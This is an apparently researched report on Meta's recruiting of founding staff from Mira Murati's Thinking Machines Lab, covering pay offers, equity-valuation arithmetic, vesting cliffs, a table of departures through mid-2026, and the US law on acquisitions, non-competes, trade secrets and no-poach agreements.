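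In September 2026 the Journal again reported that Meta had offered Tulloch more than $1 billion and potentially $1.5 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the article. The lower end of Wired's range is easy to believe because it matches what other newspapers reported for Pang and Deitke, who both accepted, but the billion-dollar offer has no such parallel. Meta very likely offered Tulloch a package that could be counted as worth $1 billion, but it is unknown how much of it he could have relied on receiving.

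### A quotation Murati did not give

Wired wrote in its own words that not a single person at Thinking Machines Lab had taken Meta's offer, but many articles quote Murati as saying it. NDTV bases its headline on the supposed quotation. BGR writes that she "told Wired" and cites the Times of India as its source for the quotation.

This mistake leads to others in NDTV's article. It describes Stone as disagreeing with Murati's statement, which makes Meta's complaint about a news report look like a public quarrel with Murati. It also reports that all 50 employees rejected Meta's offers, though Meta had approached only about a quarter of them.

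The Journal also reported the underlying fact, so it doesn't rest on her account alone. It was no longer true by October, when Tulloch joined Meta after all.

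## Why staff refused at first and why some later left

Neither Wired nor the Wall Street Journal quoted anyone at Thinking Machines Lab explaining why they turned Meta down. The 2025 coverage took its reasons from the reporters, unnamed sources and people at other companies, so the reasons are less certain than the fact that staff refused.

### Reasons for refusing in 2025

Jin and Hagey emphasized the staff's loyalty to Murati. They wrote that she had won over OpenAI's research and engineering staff with her emotional intelligence and lack of ego, and that more than 20 of them followed her to the startup. Even its senior researchers have the plain title "member of technical staff". This is the reporters' description, not testimony from anyone who received an offer, but it fits what the staff did, since they had left a much larger company to work for her only months before Meta contacted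 them.

Some of Wired's unnamed sources questioned Alexandr Wang's leadership and relative lack of experience, and others found Meta's plans for AI products uninspiring. Wired did not say whether any of these sources had received an offer from Meta.

Jin and Hagey reported similar doubts among OpenAI researchers who had rebuffed Meta. According to people familiar with the matter, those researchers wanted to work at a smaller company and did not want their work used in a product that depended on advertising. They also thought OpenAI was the closest to building AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Murati's staff could easily have shared the first two views, but they had left OpenAI, so the third can't have mattered much to them.

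Outsiders also attributed the refusals to money, because the staff already had equity in a company worth $12 billion.

### What share of the startup would equal $1 billion?

At a valuation of $12 billion, $1 billion is one twelfth of the company, or 8.3%. At $40 billion, a valuation that came up in later funding talks, it is 2.5%. A researcher would need to own more than that to match a $1 billion offer, for three reasons:

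- **Dilution.** The startup will issue new shares to investors and new employees, so each existing stake becomes a smaller percentage of the company.
- **Difficulty of selling.** Buyers of private shares usually want a discount, because they can't easily resell them.
- **Failure.** In a cheap sale, the investors' liquidation preference would probably leave the staff with nothing.

The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose dilution shrinks every stake by 20%, buyers pay 25% less than the official valuation, and the startup has a 50% chance of failing. A stake is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3 times its headline value. The table shows the share a researcher would need today, assuming a surviving startup is worth $12 billion or $40 billion when the shares can be sold.

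| Adjustment (cumulative) | Share needed at $12 billion | Share needed at $40 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Dilution of 20% | 10.4% | 3.1% |
| Resale discount of 25% | 13.9% | 4.2% |
| Even chance of failure | 27.8% | 8.3% |

Under these assumptions, the discounts cancel the whole rise from $12 billion to $40 billion. The $12 billion column is deliberately harsh because it is based on the startup never growing, and its investors clearly expected growth.

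A 27.8% stake was out of reach for Andrew Tulloch, the target of the billion-dollar offer, but 8.3% was just about possible for a co-founder. After the seed round, about 83% of the company remained for Murati, her co-founders and the staff. If the six co-founders had split that share equally and left nothing for anyone else, each would have had just under 14%. Tulloch could have justified his refusal on financial grounds if he had a large stake and expected the startup's value to more than triple.

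The financial case for staying looks weaker for most of his colleagues. An early researcher with 0.5% of the startup, for example, might have been offered $200 million, the bottom of the range that Wired reported. At a $40 billion valuation, the stake would nominally be worth $200 million, but the same discounts reduce that to $60 million. The startup would have to be valued at about $133 billion for the discounted stake to match the offer.

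That was not an absurd hope in 2025. Jin and Hagey put the value of Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had started about five years earlier, at $170 billion. Meta's offers should also be valued below their stated amounts, because they depended on Meta's share price and on the recruit staying for years. But a recruit could sell Meta's shares as soon as they vested.

If the reported offers are roughly right, most people who refused them were probably not maximizing their expected wealth. They may have been extremely optimistic about the startup or felt that a second fortune would add little to the first. Loyalty and distaste for Meta's products therefore seem to have mattered, though the evidence for them is secondhand.

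### The one-year cliff

*Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (Business Insider, May 2026) reported that 13 of the 42 founding team members had left. Meta had hired seven of them, OpenAI five and Elon Musk's xAI one. Four sources attributed the departures mainly to the size of rivals' offers and the one-year vesting cliff.

The cliff gave staff a reason to delay, but a fairly weak one for anyone with a very large offer. The researcher with 0.5% would have forfeited everything by leaving in August 2025, six months after starting. Staying until February 2026 would have secured a quarter of the stake, worth $15 million at a $12 billion valuation. If Meta was sure to repeat its $200 million offer, waiting cost almost nothing. If it might not, the researcher was risking $200 million to secure $15 million, and should have waited only if the chance of a repeat was at least 92.5%:

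(chance × $200 million) + $15 million = $200 million

Meta could also have removed the problem by adding $15 million to the signing bonus.

The cliff matters more when the offer is smaller. If a colleague has 0.1% of the startup and an outside offer of $6 million over four years, waiting for the cliff secures $3 million. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a repeat offer is at least 50%. The cliff better explains when ordinary engineers left than why people refused hundreds of millions of dollars.

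This explanation also has to fit the dates. An employee normally reaches the vesting cliff one year after their own start date, not one year after the company's public launch. Contrary Research reports that the startup had recruited about 30 researchers by February 2025, so most of the early staff would have passed the cliff by the end of February 2026. The table shows the latest date each person could have started and still left with equity.

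| Who left | When | Latest start date to clear a one-year cliff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulloch | October 2025 | October 2024 |
| Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | mid-January 2026 | mid-January 2025 |
| Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak | by late February 2026 | late February 2025 |
| Joshua Gross | by March 2026 | March 2025 |

The moves to Meta in early 2026 fit this account well. *Thinking Machines Lab loses two more founding members to Meta* (Drecksler, 2026) reported on February 28 that Gibson and Shpak had left for Meta in recent weeks, and The Next Web dates Gross's arrival there to March.

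Tulloch's departure is hard to explain by a vesting cliff. He would have had to start in October 2024, within weeks of Murati's resignation from OpenAI, to clear a standard one-year cliff. He had also refused Meta only a couple of months before he accepted, and no anniversary of the startup's public launch fell between the two decisions. Meta may have improved its terms or compensated him for the equity he gave up, but his final package is not public.

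Zoph and Metz left before the first anniversary of the launch, but both could have passed a one-year vesting cliff by January 2026 if their vesting began when they joined Murati. Zoph had resigned from OpenAI in September 2024, and Metz also left that year to join her, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

Woo and Palazzolo report in *Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation* that Murati told staff she had fired Zoph for poor performance and speaking with competitors. According to Kahn and Goldman, Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, said Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving. Simo also said OpenAI had been working on the hire for several weeks.

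Several facts about the startup's vesting terms would help to settle the question, but none of them is public:

- the date on which each person's vesting began
- whether the co-founders had a cliff at all, since founders often negotiate their own terms
- whether any equity vested early when the startup dismissed someone
- whether staff held shares or options, which they would have had to pay to exercise
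- whether Meta or OpenAI paid recruits for equity they lost

The startup was still working on its equity plan in 2026. Its *Compensation Partner* job listing, which Business Insider dates to March, is for someone to build the "equity compensation framework" and design pay programs that retain sought-after staff. The salary is $250,000 to $425,000. Dan Walter, a pay consultant, told Business Insider that some in his field now want the vesting cliff to come after five years instead of one. A five-year cliff would make leaving more expensive, but it is hard to see why a researcher with other offers would accept one.

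### Cash pay at a young lab

Business Insider found that the startup advertised salaries of $350,000 to $475,000 for software engineers. Andreessen Horowitz's job board lists the same range for research posts. These salaries are close to Meta's top base salaries, so base pay explains very little about why some staff left. Meta's advantage was in bonuses and in stock that its employees could sell.

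Outside recruiters also offered far more cash. Sam Agre of the firm People In AI told Business Insider that he sent the startup's rank-and-file staff messages with subject lines promising $1.5 million in cash "and up", three to four times the advertised salaries. This was a recruiter's opening pitch, not a contract, and Agre said he resorted to it because these people were so hard to poach. His messages are evidence that ordinary staff had tempting alternatives, but also that many were ignoring him.

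Kahn and Goldman argued in January 2026 that young labs can't afford to give many employees cash packages in the high six or seven figures, even after raising huge sums. This seems a little too strong for Thinking Machines Lab. Paying all of its roughly 50 employees $1.5 million each in 2025 would have cost $75 million a year, less than 4% of its $2 billion seed round. By May 2026 the startup had more than 150 employees, and paying them all the same amount would have cost at least $225 million a year. It could have paid this only by spending less on the chips and data centers its researchers needed.

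The startup could not have matched Meta's largest offers in cash. Paying a dozen people $50 million each would have cost $600 million a year, which would have used up the seed money in little more than three years even if the startup spent nothing on computing or other salaries.

Kahn and Goldman gave other reasons why the young labs were struggling to keep staff. OpenAI and Anthropic had talked about going public within a year or two, which would let their employees sell shares much sooner than Murati's could. The established labs were also priority customers for Nvidia's chips, so a researcher at a small lab might have to wait for the computing power to run an experiment. Thinking Machines Lab had released only Tinker and had said little about how it would make money.

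A former OpenAI researcher in contact with the startup's staff told Kahn and Goldman that people there had been frustrated by an unclear product direction, though the problem had "been resolved more recently". The researcher said the January departures had more to do with money than anything else, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages". The account is secondhand, but it agrees with what Business Insider's sources said four months later.

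Researchers may also have become less patient about money. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some of them expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of developing new models. A researcher who expects to command high pay for only a few more years has good reason to prefer Meta's stock now to a startup's stock later. Researchers also weighed computing power, influence over what a company builds and the freedom to pursue a preferred technical approach, according to the same article.

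### The loss of senior colleagues

By mid-January 2026, three of the six co-founders had left, including Zoph, the chief technology officer. Five employees left in a single week that month, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. As the group broke up, anyone who had stayed partly to work with Zoph or Metz had less reason to remain.

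The departures also threatened the value of the remaining employees' equity. Murati was trying to raise money at a valuation of $50 billion, and The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that investors had grown uneasy. A 0.5% stake would be worth $250 million on paper at that valuation, compared with $60 million at the old valuation of $12 billion. If employees thought the higher valuation was becoming less likely, an outside offer would have looked better even if it hadn't increased. The former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo had hired Murati's senior people partly to disrupt her fundraising, but this is speculation.

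Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz had become unhappy before they left. At the time, the startup lagged behind OpenAI and other rivals in releasing products, according to the New York Times account reproduced by Infinity Compliance. Kahn and Goldman noticed that all three would work under Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, rather than under its head of research. They took this as a possible sign that the three wanted to do more applied work.

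The January departures make the cliff's effect harder to test. Gibson, Shpak and Gross joined Meta shortly after many early employees would have passed the cliff, but also shortly after the startup lost several of its leaders. Both explanations predict a wave of resignations in February and March 2026. If the cliff mattered more, employees who started later should also have left later, soon after their own anniversaries. Nobody outside the companies can check this without the start dates. Both probably contributed, since employees lose less by leaving once they pass the cliff, but passing it does not by itself give them a reason to go.

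By Business Insider's count, 29 of the 42 founding team members were still at the startup in May 2026. By then it was also hiring researchers from Meta, as well as losing researchers to Meta.

Doubts about Wang did not put off everyone, either. Albergotti reports that Tulloch worked in TBD Lab, which Wang led. Metz moved from OpenAI to Meta in August 2026 and, according to Fried, reports directly to Wang. By then Meta had released several new models, so recruits had more to judge Wang by than in the summer of 2025. People also seem to have found it easier to join a company they already knew. Tulloch had spent 11 years at Meta before 2023, according to 凤凰网科技, and Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz were returning to OpenAI.

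### What the leavers said

The people who left have said little about why. One former member of the founding team told Business Insider anonymously, "I got an opportunity that I couldn't turn down." This person, who had shared notes with peers, said some offers were worth hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years. This is the most direct evidence that money drew people away, though it comes from one person.

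Gross wrote on LinkedIn that he "had a blast" working on Tinker's early vision and had helped take the product from "zero to one". He may have felt that the part of the job he liked best was over, though he did not say so in the passages Business Insider quotes.

When Tulloch left in October 2025, a spokesperson for the startup said he was pursuing a different path "for personal reasons", according to a Journal report cited by Reuters. Companies use that phrase for almost any resignation.

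Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave, gave the fullest explanation. In a public message in July 2026, she said she had been sick more often and more severely over the previous seven months than ever before (summarized in Ramesh, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles*). She described feeling guilty about taking sick leave while her colleagues rushed to release Inkling, the startup's first model with downloadable weights. She found the endless duties of a founder unsustainable, and Axios reports that she wanted a more focused role. Nothing in her account concerns pay, and she left about 17 months after the startup's launch, past any one-year vesting cliff.

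Tulloch's reasons for later leaving Meta are also unclear. Albergotti reports that he waited until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant in September 2026, but could not establish why he was leaving. The Ukrainian report *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (InternetUA, 2026) says that he went to Anthropic to make its models more efficient to train and run.

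## Who left the startup, when, and for which company

Andrew Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave Thinking Machines Lab, in October 2025. By the end of July 2026, at least 14 members of the founding team had left, including four of the six co-founders. Meta hired more people from the founding team than any other company did, but OpenAI hired more of the co-founders.

The table lists the departures in rough order of date. Where the exact date is not public, it gives the latest possible one.

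| Name | Role at the startup | New employer | Date | Announced or reported by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Andrew Tulloch | Co-founder | Meta | October 2025 | Wall Street Journal, October 11 |
| Barret Zoph | Co-founder, chief technology officer | OpenAI | January 2026 | Murati and OpenAI's Fidji Simo, January 14 |
| Luke Metz | Co-founder | OpenAI | January 2026 | Simo, January 14 |
| Sam Schoenholz | Founding team, researcher | OpenAI | January 2026 | Simo, January 14 |
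| Lia Guy | Researcher | OpenAI | January 2026 | Press reports, January 15 |
| Ian O'Connell | Researcher | Not reported | January 2026 | Press reports, January 15 |
| Christian Gibson | Founding team, engineer | Meta | By late February 2026 | Drecksler, February 28 |
| Noah Shpak | Founding team, engineer | Meta | By late February 2026 | Drecksler, February 28 |
| Devendra Chaplot | Founding team, researcher | xAI | March 2026 | The Next Web, April 21 |
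| Joshua Gross | Founding team, engineer | Meta | March 2026 | Business Insider, mid-April |
| Jolene Parish | Security specialist | OpenAI | By April 2026 | Press reports, April |
| Mark Jen | Founding team, engineer | Meta | By April 2026 | Business Insider, April |
| Yinghai Lu | Founding team, engineer | Meta | By April 2026 | Business Insider, April |
| Lilian Weng | Co-founder | OpenAI | July 2026 | Weng, late July |

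### Tulloch's move in October 2025

Tulloch told his colleagues on a Friday that he was leaving, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*, and the Journal published the news the next day. The startup had released Tinker days before. Ten weeks earlier, the Journal had reported that he had turned Meta down.

A spokesperson for the startup confirmed the departure to the Journal. Shah wrote for Reuters that the agency could not immediately verify the report and that Meta had not responded. At first, then, the only public evidence that he had gone to Meta was the Journal's story. Albergotti later placed him on the Meta team that builds its language models, which confirmed the move.

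CTech's *The $1.5 billion engineer* and The Next Web both treat the pay package he refused in the summer as the one he later accepted. Shah, who worked from the same Journal report, wrote only that Meta had offered him that package earlier.

Of the seven founding-team members Meta hired, only Tulloch is on record as having refused earlier. Wired and the Journal did not list the employees Meta approached in 2025, so the other six may also have refused then, or they may have first heard from Meta in 2026.

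### The January 2026 departures to OpenAI

On Wednesday, January 14, 2026, Murati announced on X that the startup had parted ways with Zoph. Soumith Chintala, the creator of PyTorch, would replace him as chief technology officer. Shortly afterwards, Simo posted that OpenAI had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) covered both posts that evening. Storyboard18's *Mira Murati’s thinking machines loses co-founders as senior leaders return to OpenAI* noted that Murati had not publicly mentioned the departure of Metz, a second co-founder.

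Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI gave different accounts of Zoph's exit, though neither disputes that he went to OpenAI. Murati told staff that the startup had dismissed him over his conduct, according to the technology publication Core Memory. Simo told OpenAI's staff that OpenAI did not share the startup's concerns. Kahn and Goldman, who relay both accounts, got no on-record response from Zoph or either company, so both accounts remain claims by competing employers.

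Metz and Schoenholz would report to Zoph at OpenAI, so Simo had hired a small team that already worked together. The next day, the press reported that Lia Guy and Ian O'Connell were also leaving the startup. Guy was going to OpenAI, but O'Connell's destination is unclear. This matches The Decoder's count of five departures that week, four of them to OpenAI.

OpenAI also hired Jolene Parish, a security specialist, according to Infinity Compliance's *Meta poaches another founding member from Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab*. Parish, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Guy bring OpenAI's hires to five, which matches the number in Business Insider's May tally.

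According to biographies on the startup's website and in the press, all five had worked at OpenAI before. Schoenholz, for example, had led an OpenAI team that worked on scaling up training reliably. If these five were among the 20 or so colleagues who followed Murati out of the company, OpenAI had rehired about a quarter of that group by the spring.

Devendra Chaplot left in March and was the only one of the departing staff to join xAI. Chaplot had previously led research at Mistral on multimodal models, which work with images as well as text.

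### Whom Meta hired in 2026

Christian Gibson and Noah Shpak were the next known to move to Meta after Tulloch. Joshua Gross followed in March, and in April Business Insider reported that Mark Jen and Yinghai Lu had also moved, bringing the known total to six, including Tulloch. The startup's website had short biographies of its early staff, which, along with later press reports, give some idea of the hires' backgrounds.

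| Recruit | Specialty | Earlier work at Meta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tulloch | Machine learning systems | Yes, 11 years |
| Gibson | Supercomputers for training large models, at OpenAI | None listed |
| Shpak | Machine learning engineering and data | None listed |
| Gross | Product and research infrastructure, including Tinker | Yes |
| Jen | Infrastructure | Yes, immediately before the startup |
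| Lu | Inference | Yes |

At least four of the six were therefore returning to Meta. Its managers could consult colleagues who had worked with them, and the recruits knew how the company operated. The word "poach" is also slightly one-sided, since Murati had hired Jen from Meta.

Most of these people specialize in the engineering around a model rather than the design of the model itself. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work in step for weeks, and a single failed part can hold up the rest. Systems engineers write the software that divides the work among the chips and recovers from failures. Lu specializes in inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests. Small savings on each answer matter a lot to Meta because it puts its AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

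OpenAI's January recruits, by contrast, included two co-founders known for research and a former head of research. But the two companies' hires don't divide neatly into engineers and researchers, since Tulloch did both and Parish worked in security.

Gross is the best documented of the 2026 recruits. He was a founding member of the startup's technical staff and one of the main builders of Tinker, the only product it had on sale when he left. He joined Meta in March and is part of its engineering leadership, according to Infinity Compliance, which cites his LinkedIn profile. The Next Web reports that he leads engineering teams within Meta Superintelligence Labs and had previously worked at both Meta and OpenAI.

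Tianyi Zhang, another of the startup's researchers, also went to Meta. Business Insider does not count Zhang as part of the founding team, so this move is not one of the seven.

### Five or seven?

In mid-April 2026, several outlets reported that Meta had hired five founding members of Thinking Machines Lab. On April 16, *Meta Hires Fifth Talent From Mira Murati's Startup* (Ziyauddin, 2026), in NewsX, described Gross as the fifth, and The Next Web was still using that number on April 21. Business Insider, which had broken the news about Gross, soon raised its count to seven after finding that Meta had also hired Jen and Lu.

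The counts of five and seven are consistent, because reporters knew of five moves in the middle of the month and two more a little later. The first public sign that an engineer has changed jobs is often an updated LinkedIn profile. Gross had been at Meta for at least two weeks, and perhaps more than six, before the press noticed. Jen and Lu could easily have been there already when other outlets were still reporting five moves.

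Infinity Compliance's version makes a different mistake by calling Gross the fifth founding member to *leave the startup* in recent months. Business Insider was counting only people who had gone to Meta. Six others (Tulloch, Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz, Gibson and Shpak) had already left the startup before the news about Gross came out.

Only six of the seven founding team members who went to Meta can be identified with any confidence. The American Bazaar, summarizing Business Insider's May article, reports that Meta took seven founding team members "along with a star AI researcher". That researcher is probably Zhang, so Zhang is probably not the seventh.

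The missing person had probably joined Meta by mid-April, because the count of five must have included someone besides Tulloch, Gibson, Shpak and Gross. Adding Jen and Lu to that five gives seven. The missing person may be O'Connell, who left in January, since neither Kahn and Goldman nor The Decoder reported where he went. This is a guess based on the counts, and he may have joined another company, or Business Insider may not have counted him as part of the founding team.

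### Did the startup lose most of its founding team?

On April 21, The Next Web counted nine people who had left Murati's company, five for Meta, three for OpenAI and one for xAI. Those figures do not support its claim that the company had "lost the majority of the team it was built around", because a majority of a 38-person founding team would be 20.

Business Insider's total in May was about 13. At first sight four more people had resigned in a few weeks, but the named departures suggest another explanation:

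9 (The Next Web) + 2 (Guy and Parish, to OpenAI) + 2 (Jen and Lu, to Meta) = 13

Guy had left in January and Parish by April, so most or all of the increase came from a fuller count of people who had already gone, not from new resignations in late April and May.

Even 13 is well short of a majority of the founding team. The exact proportion depends on which count of the team you use, since the startup evidently kept adding early recruits to the team.

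| Size of the founding team | The Next Web's 9 departures | Business Insider's 13 departures | Departures needed for a majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29, at launch | 31% | 45% | 15 |
| 38, later in 2025 | 24% | 34% | 20 |
| 42, in May 2026 | 21% | 31% | 22 |

The 45% in the first row is too high if any of the 13 who left had joined after the launch, because they were never part of the group being counted. The bottom row is the most reliable because Business Insider produced both of its numbers together. Meta's seven recruits make up 17% of the group in that row.

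Three of the six co-founders, Tulloch, Zoph and Metz, had left by April, so "majority" was not quite true of the co-founders either. The Next Web names Murati and the chief scientist, John Schulman, among the leaders who remained but does not mention Weng, who was also still there. The claim would be easier to understand if its writer thought she had left.

The seniority of the people who left matters more than the percentage, because a company can lose 13 junior employees out of 42 and recover within months. Murati had lost her chief technology officer, two other co-founders and one of the main engineers on Tinker.

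### What was new in April 2026

The news in April was that Gross, Jen and Lu had joined Meta. The rest of the story, including Zuckerberg's approach to Murati and the moves by Gibson and Shpak, was at least several weeks old.

About a year passed between Zuckerberg's approach to Murati and the news about Gross, and nobody is known to have moved to Meta in roughly the first five months. Many April articles told all of this together. The Next Web's opening summary goes straight from Murati's refusal to the five hires, which the site called a "systematic talent raid" in its headline. A reader new to the story could conclude that Murati had just rejected Meta and that Zuckerberg had retaliated at once.

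"Systematic" is a fair description of Meta's recruiting in the summer of 2025, when Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang were personally contacting the startup's staff. The evidence for 2026 is weaker, because the reports show that people changed jobs but not who made first contact. An engineer who had worked at Meta before and had just seen three co-founders leave might well have contacted a former manager without being recruited.

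Four people, including two co-founders, left the startup for OpenAI in one week in January, while seven joined Meta over about six months.

### Departures after May 2026

In late July, Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave. *翁荔因健康问题离职Thinking Machines Lab后次日重返OpenAI* (2026), published by the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, dates her farewell letter to July 27 and her last working day to July 28. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* (Constantin, 2026) dates the announcement to July 28. By July 29, The Information had reported that OpenAI was rehiring her, and OpenAI had confirmed it.

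Weng first joined OpenAI in about 2018 and rose to vice president of research and safety. In her new job she leads a team that supports OpenAI's internal research, including work on recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better AI systems). 虎嗅网 reports that her research interests were already moving in this direction at the startup.

Her exit left Murati and Schulman as the only co-founders still at the company. The startup had now lost a majority of its co-founders, though still not of its founding team.

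虎嗅网 puts total departures after Weng left at 13 of 42. That is Business Insider's figure from May, when she was still there, so the total should be at least 14, a third of the 42. FutureSearch also puts the loss at roughly a third by mid-2026, but it cites Business Insider, so it is not an independent check.

Three of the four departed co-founders soon changed jobs again. Metz moved to Meta, and Tulloch left it. Zoph left OpenAI for Google DeepMind in August, according to 机器之心's *被开除的Thinking Machines CTO，又离开OpenAI回谷歌了* (2026). If Meta kept its other six recruits, it then had seven members of Murati's founding team, as it did in April, but with Metz in Tulloch's place.

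## Buying a company and hiring its staff under US law

Under US law, the buyer of a company needs the consent of that company's board and usually has to notify the government. A rival can hire one of the company's researchers with only the researcher's agreement. Murati's power to block a sale of her company therefore did not let her stop employees from resigning. In an intermediate kind of deal, the buyer pays a startup for a stake or a license and hires its leaders, as Meta did with Scale AI in June 2025.

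### Three ways to get a company's researchers

In an outright purchase, the startup's board and then its shareholders approve the price. If the deal is large enough, both companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and wait, usually for 30 days. After that the buyer pays, the investors collect what they are owed, and the other shareholders divide the rest. The buyer gets the company's code, patents and contracts, though some contracts let a customer leave when the owner changes. The employees can still resign the next day, so buyers often hold back part of the price and pay it to key people over several years.

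In a letter to the antitrust agencies, three Democratic senators use the term "reverse acqui-hire" for a deal that falls between buying a company and only hiring its staff (Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, 2026). The buyer signs one contract with the startup, for a minority stake or the right to use its technology, and separate employment contracts with its leaders. The startup survives but loses the people who built it. Its board normally has to approve the license or stake, so Murati's deciding vote would probably have stopped this kind of deal too.

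In direct hiring, the recruiter makes no deal with the startup at all.

| | Outright purchase | Stake or license, plus the leaders | Hiring individuals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must agree | The board and the shareholders | The board and each person hired | Each person hired |
| Who gets the money | The shareholders | The startup or its shareholders, and the people hired | The people hired |
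| What investors are left with | Cash or the buyer's shares | Usually some cash, and shares in a weaker company | Shares in a weaker company |
| Code and contracts | Go to the buyer | Stay with the startup, though the buyer may license the code | Stay with the startup |
| Advance notice to regulators | Yes, above a size threshold | Depends on the terms | No |

Suppose that Meta had been willing to pay the startup's full $12 billion valuation, and that the seed investors owned one sixth of the company. An outright purchase would have returned their $2 billion. If Meta had instead bought 49% of every shareholder's stake, it would have paid $5.88 billion. The seed investors would have received $980 million of that and kept 8.5% of a company whose leaders had left. If Meta had hired seven people for a hypothetical $100 million each, it would have spent $700 million and the investors would have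 received nothing.

### Meta's dealings with four other AI companies

Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Alexandr Wang moved to Meta as part of the deal. According to Senator Warren and colleagues, Scale AI cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks. Google, its largest customer, and many others left because they now saw it as effectively part of a competitor. One investor compared the company to a "gutted fish". The senators chose this example to argue for tougher enforcement, but they took these details from news reports. Meta's stake probably did more damage than the loss of Wang, since customers would have had less reason to leave if Scale AI had stayed independent.

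Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, but Ilya Sutskever turned Zuckerberg down. Meta then recruited Daniel Gross, the startup's chief executive and Sutskever's co-founder. The Verge reported in June 2025 that Gross and Nat Friedman were about to take joint charge of Meta's AI assistant, under Wang. Zuckerberg also hired staff from Thinking Machines Lab after failing to buy it, but its chief executive stayed.

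Meta's talks with Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also ended without a formal offer. Hiring Perplexity's engineers would have been a poor substitute for buying the company, because they could not have brought its users or business contracts with them. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, had little to offer a buyer in the spring of 2025 except its researchers.

In June 2026 Meta hired the founders of Virtue AI, a startup that works on the security of AI systems. The startup's investors may have gained if Meta also paid the company, as it had paid Scale AI, but not if Meta only gave the founders jobs.

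### California's ban on non-compete agreements

A non-compete agreement is an employee's promise not to work for a rival for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce such promises if they cover a reasonable period and area, according to *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition*, the law firm Seyfarth Shaw's guide for employers. California, where both Meta and Thinking Machines Lab are based, does not enforce them.

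The main rule is short. The text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600* makes any contract that restrains someone from a lawful profession, trade or business "to that extent void", with a few exceptions. Two companion sections close off ways around it:

- Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600.1* makes it unlawful even to put a void non-compete in an employment contract. Employers who had already done so had until February 14, 2024, to tell the affected staff that the clause had no force.
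- Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5* makes such a clause unenforceable wherever and whenever the employee signed it, and forbids the employer to try.

Murati therefore could not have kept her researchers from Meta by having them sign contracts in a state that allows noncompetes, and she could not easily have done it through a severance agreement either. In the 2015 case of Golden v. California Emergency Physicians Medical Group, a federal appeals court held that section 16600 can also apply to a clause in a legal settlement. The court noted that the statute never uses the word "compete" and covers every contract that restrains someone's work, according to Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California*.

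Under one of the exceptions, the seller of a business can generally promise the buyer not to compete with it in the area where it operates, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. If Meta had bought Thinking Machines Lab, it could have asked the co-founders for that promise when they sold their shares. Meta instead hired Andrew Tulloch directly, without that protection, and he left for Anthropic about 11 months later.

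An employer in California can still reward people for staying, for example with a vesting schedule, and can require them to keep its secrets.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. At an AI lab, that could include unreleased code, the mix of training data, or a record of which expensive experiments failed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and a similar California law let the owner sue anyone who improperly takes, discloses or uses the secret. The owner can ask for damages and a court order against further use.

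It is hard to separate a startup's trade secrets from its researchers' skills. The startup would have a strong case against a researcher who copied its training code onto a personal drive and took it to Meta, but not against one who had only become very good at training models, even though Meta is paying for that skill. The federal act does not allow a judge to keep someone out of a new job simply because of what that person knows. California's courts have also rejected the theory that a new job can be blocked because the employee would inevitably use the old employer's secrets.

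Thinking Machines Lab had also promised to publish papers and code often. Anything it published was no longer secret, so the company had less to sue over.

It is unclear whether the startup took legal action over any of Meta's hires. There might be no public record of a claim, because companies often begin with a private letter and many employment disputes go to arbitration. The best-known accusation against someone who left concerns Barret Zoph, whom Murati reportedly said she had fired partly for speaking with competitors. Zoph went to OpenAI, not Meta, and talking to a competitor is not in itself misuse of a trade secret.

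### Agreements not to recruit

Murati and Zuckerberg would have broken the law by agreeing not to recruit each other's staff. Employers compete for workers, and a bare agreement not to recruit from each other restrains that competition in the same way as a price-fixing agreement. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements, and the companies settled and agreed to stop. Since 2016 the department has said that it may prosecute these agreements as crimes.

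US law is more likely to allow a promise not to recruit another company's employees when it supports a genuine transaction. A company that shares confidential information with a possible buyer often asks for such a promise, lasting a year or so, because the buyer is about to learn who its best employees are. Asking for one would have been Murati's best chance to protect her team by contract. But Zuckerberg had little reason to agree unless she was seriously considering a sale, and she does not seem to have been.

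### When companies must notify the government

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, or HSR Act, requires companies to report large mergers and acquisitions before completing them, so that the government can object while the two businesses are still separate. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the basic threshold at $133.9 million from February 17, 2026, up from $126.4 million when Zuckerberg approached Murati. Between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, whether companies must report a deal also depends on their size. Above $535.5 million, companies of any size must generally report the deal.

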